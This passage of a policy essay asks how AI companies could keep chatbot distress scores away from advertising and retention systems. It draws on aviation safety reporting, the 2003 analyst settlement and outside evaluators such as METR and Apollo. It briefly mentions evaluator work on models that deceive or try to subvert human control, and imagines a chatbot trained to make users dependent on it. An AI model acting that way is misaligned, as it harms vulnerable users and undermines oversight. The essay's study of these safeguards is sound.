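OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sits above the company's managers and can settle some disputes. It can delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns.

That power suits large, visible decisions such as a launch. Repurposing is more likely to come from small decisions, such as changing an ad threshold or letting a notification system read a score, which may never reach a board. Within the company, good product results can outweigh safety concerns, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

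Anthropic's safety team includes product specialists, so it is not organisationally separate. Neither company appears to have said publicly who manages the staff who set distress thresholds, or whether another team needs their permission to use a score.

### Confidential reports and flight data in aviation

US aviation moved safety reports away from the regulator because pilots were afraid to file them. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

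The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral custodian, with FAA funding. The system works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or other worker sends NASA a report, with contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the person for more detail.
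3. They return the strip as proof of filing and remove identifying details from the report.
4. NASA adds reports to a public database and sends out warnings about urgent hazards.

The FAA may not punish anyone on the basis of a safety report submitted to NASA, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. If the FAA discovers an accidental violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days.

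NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. People evidently trust the system, although the waiver also gives them a selfish reason to use it. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how common a problem is.

Flight-recorder programmes keep the data inside the airline. Software searches the recordings for events such as an approach that was too fast, and analysts study them without knowing who was flying. Only a gatekeeper, usually a representative of the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew. If the recording is puzzling, the gatekeeper can ask the pilots what happened. The FAA receives combined data and cannot use it for enforcement, except against criminal or deliberate acts.

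Under Annex 19 of the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, states must ensure that nobody uses protected safety data for disciplinary proceedings, public disclosure or any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety, unless a listed exception applies. This is much stricter than the European compatibility test, because even a related commercial purpose would fail.

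These protections have limits. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline Comair to hand over crew reports from another voluntary programme to families suing over a crash. The same year, the pilots' union at American Airlines let its version of that programme lapse in a dispute with management over discipline. Safety reporting can therefore stop because people fear how others will use their reports.

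### Stock analysts and investment bankers

In finance, the pressure on analysts came from inside the firm. Analysts at an investment bank advised the public on which shares to buy, while their colleagues earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. A favourable rating could help win those fees. Investigators found emails in which analysts privately mocked shares they recommended.

In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their research analysts from their bankers. Analysts could no longer report to bankers, and their pay could not depend on banking revenue. Senior managers had to set the research budget without the bankers' input. The firms also had to provide research from independent companies for five years.

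*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) found that optimistic ratings became less common after the reform. Analysts whose bank had business ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, but they were still reluctant to rate it badly. The reform also made ratings less informative overall.

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, compared banks that had signed the settlement with large banks that had not. Bias fell substantially at the banks that signed but persisted at the others, although new industry rules covered both groups. This suggests that internal separation works better when it is backed by a specific order and the threat of further penalties.

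The old incentives persisted after the 2003 settlement. In 2014 the industry's regulator fined ten firms, including several that had signed the settlement, a total of $43.5 million for using their analysts to compete for a role in a planned share sale by Toys "R" Us.

| Arrangement | Feature that did most of the work | Fit for a company that runs and monitors a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's incident reports | An outside custodian, backed by a legal privilege | Good for old records, poor for detection that must act within seconds |
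| Flight-recorder programmes | A gatekeeper whom the people under observation trust | Good for analysis, since airlines also monitor their own operations |
| The analyst settlement | Separate pay, budget and reporting lines, under a court order | Good, because both groups worked for the same company |

An AI company could use a similar gatekeeper. Analysts would study distress scores without account identifiers, and anyone who wanted to link a score to an account would need the gatekeeper's permission. That would stop a team from targeting lonely users one by one, but not from changing the threshold for everyone. Chatbot users also have no union to choose a gatekeeper.

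The legal privilege that protects pilots from the FAA is a worse fit, because users need protection from the company holding their data. A rule that kept safety records from regulators could prevent the states now suing OpenAI from finding out how the company used those records.

### Hitzig's proposals for OpenAI

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day its advertising test began, after two years working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

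In the essay, which DT Next republished, Hitzig was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Hitzig did not object to advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

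Facebook is Hitzig's main precedent. It once let users vote on policy changes, then abolished the votes. In the last vote, in 2012, about 88% of roughly 668,000 voters opposed the changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of users, or some 300 million people, took part.

Hitzig proposed three alternatives:

- *Cross-subsidies.* Businesses that use AI for work people once did would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural service.
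- *A binding board.* Independent experts and representatives of users would decide which conversational data could be used to target ads, what counted as a material policy change, and what the company told users.
- *A trust or cooperative.* An independent body with a legal duty to users would control their data. Hitzig cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health data.

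OpenAI states five principles for ads. Ads should support its mission by funding wider access, and they should not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, lets users control personalisation, and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

These principles address some of Hitzig's worries about the current product, but not the central one, because the company that wrote them can change them. A board with binding authority would address that directly. Its authority would need to extend beyond ads to notifications, distress thresholds and training rewards to cover the uses most relevant to safety data. A cross-subsidy would reduce the need for advertising revenue, but OpenAI would still want people to come back.

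The cooperative is the closest to NASA's role and probably the hardest to run. MIDATA's members can take time to approve a researcher's request, but a classifier has to check messages for suicidal intent as they arrive, so the company would still have to process them itself. Some business customers already have similar control over their records because they hold the storage themselves.

### Whether embedded assessors can examine commercial use

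In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to verify adherence to "safety practices and commitments", according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Read broadly, "commitments" could include a promise not to use safety data for marketing. Sam Altman made a similar pledge about access for OpenAI.

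The programmes that followed have narrower subjects.

| Assessor | Company | Published subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from building its models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
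| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says the core goal of its risk assessments is to judge the danger of losing control of AI (METR, 2025). OpenAI's first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

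None of these descriptions mentions advertising, user retention or the reuse of scores about users. The monitoring METR tests at OpenAI looks for misbehaving AI agents, not distressed customers.

Transluce comes closest to being able to check how a company uses distress scores. If a company had trained a chatbot to make users dependent on it, a good test for manipulation might detect that behavior, but it would not show whether the training reward included distress scores. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the six-week pilot covers a limited set of models and tests, but Transluce staff can request more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce could therefore ask to see which systems read distress scores, and the public would at least learn if OpenAI refused.

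An assessor who came across commercial reuse might struggle to report it. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be removed from reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

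A company can let outside reviewers publish their conclusions while withholding much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A company could make a similar argument for withholding advertising thresholds or user retention figures.

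Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a serious weakness compared with the analyst settlement, which banks could not simply cancel. Publication still puts some pressure on Anthropic, since ending an assessment early would attract attention.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This method could be extended to the commercial reuse of safety data without much difficulty. For example, OpenAI could claim that no advertising or notification system reads a user's distress score. An assessor with access to the company's code, data-flow records and experiment history could then look for a counterexample.

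### What strict separation costs

The main argument against separation is that it can leave a safety team with less information and less influence. Staff who don't attend product meetings may learn about a harmful feature only after its launch. NASA can warn the aviation industry about hazards but cannot order airlines to fix them. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had a distinct role, when money was tight.

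Outside assessors also have limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx objects that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. One assessor, Apollo, must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

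Blocking data in both directions would also make detection worse, because safety teams rely on product data. A company could instead let the safety team receive product data but require a gatekeeper to approve any score about a user before it goes back. Safety staff could attend product meetings while their pay and budget came from outside the product division, as the analyst settlement required for research.

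Someone would still have to decide how many users a company should be willing to lose for a safer threshold. The chief executive may have good reasons to overrule the safety team, for example when a classifier blocks too many harmless conversations. If the company had to report each such decision to a board committee, someone outside management would at least see it.
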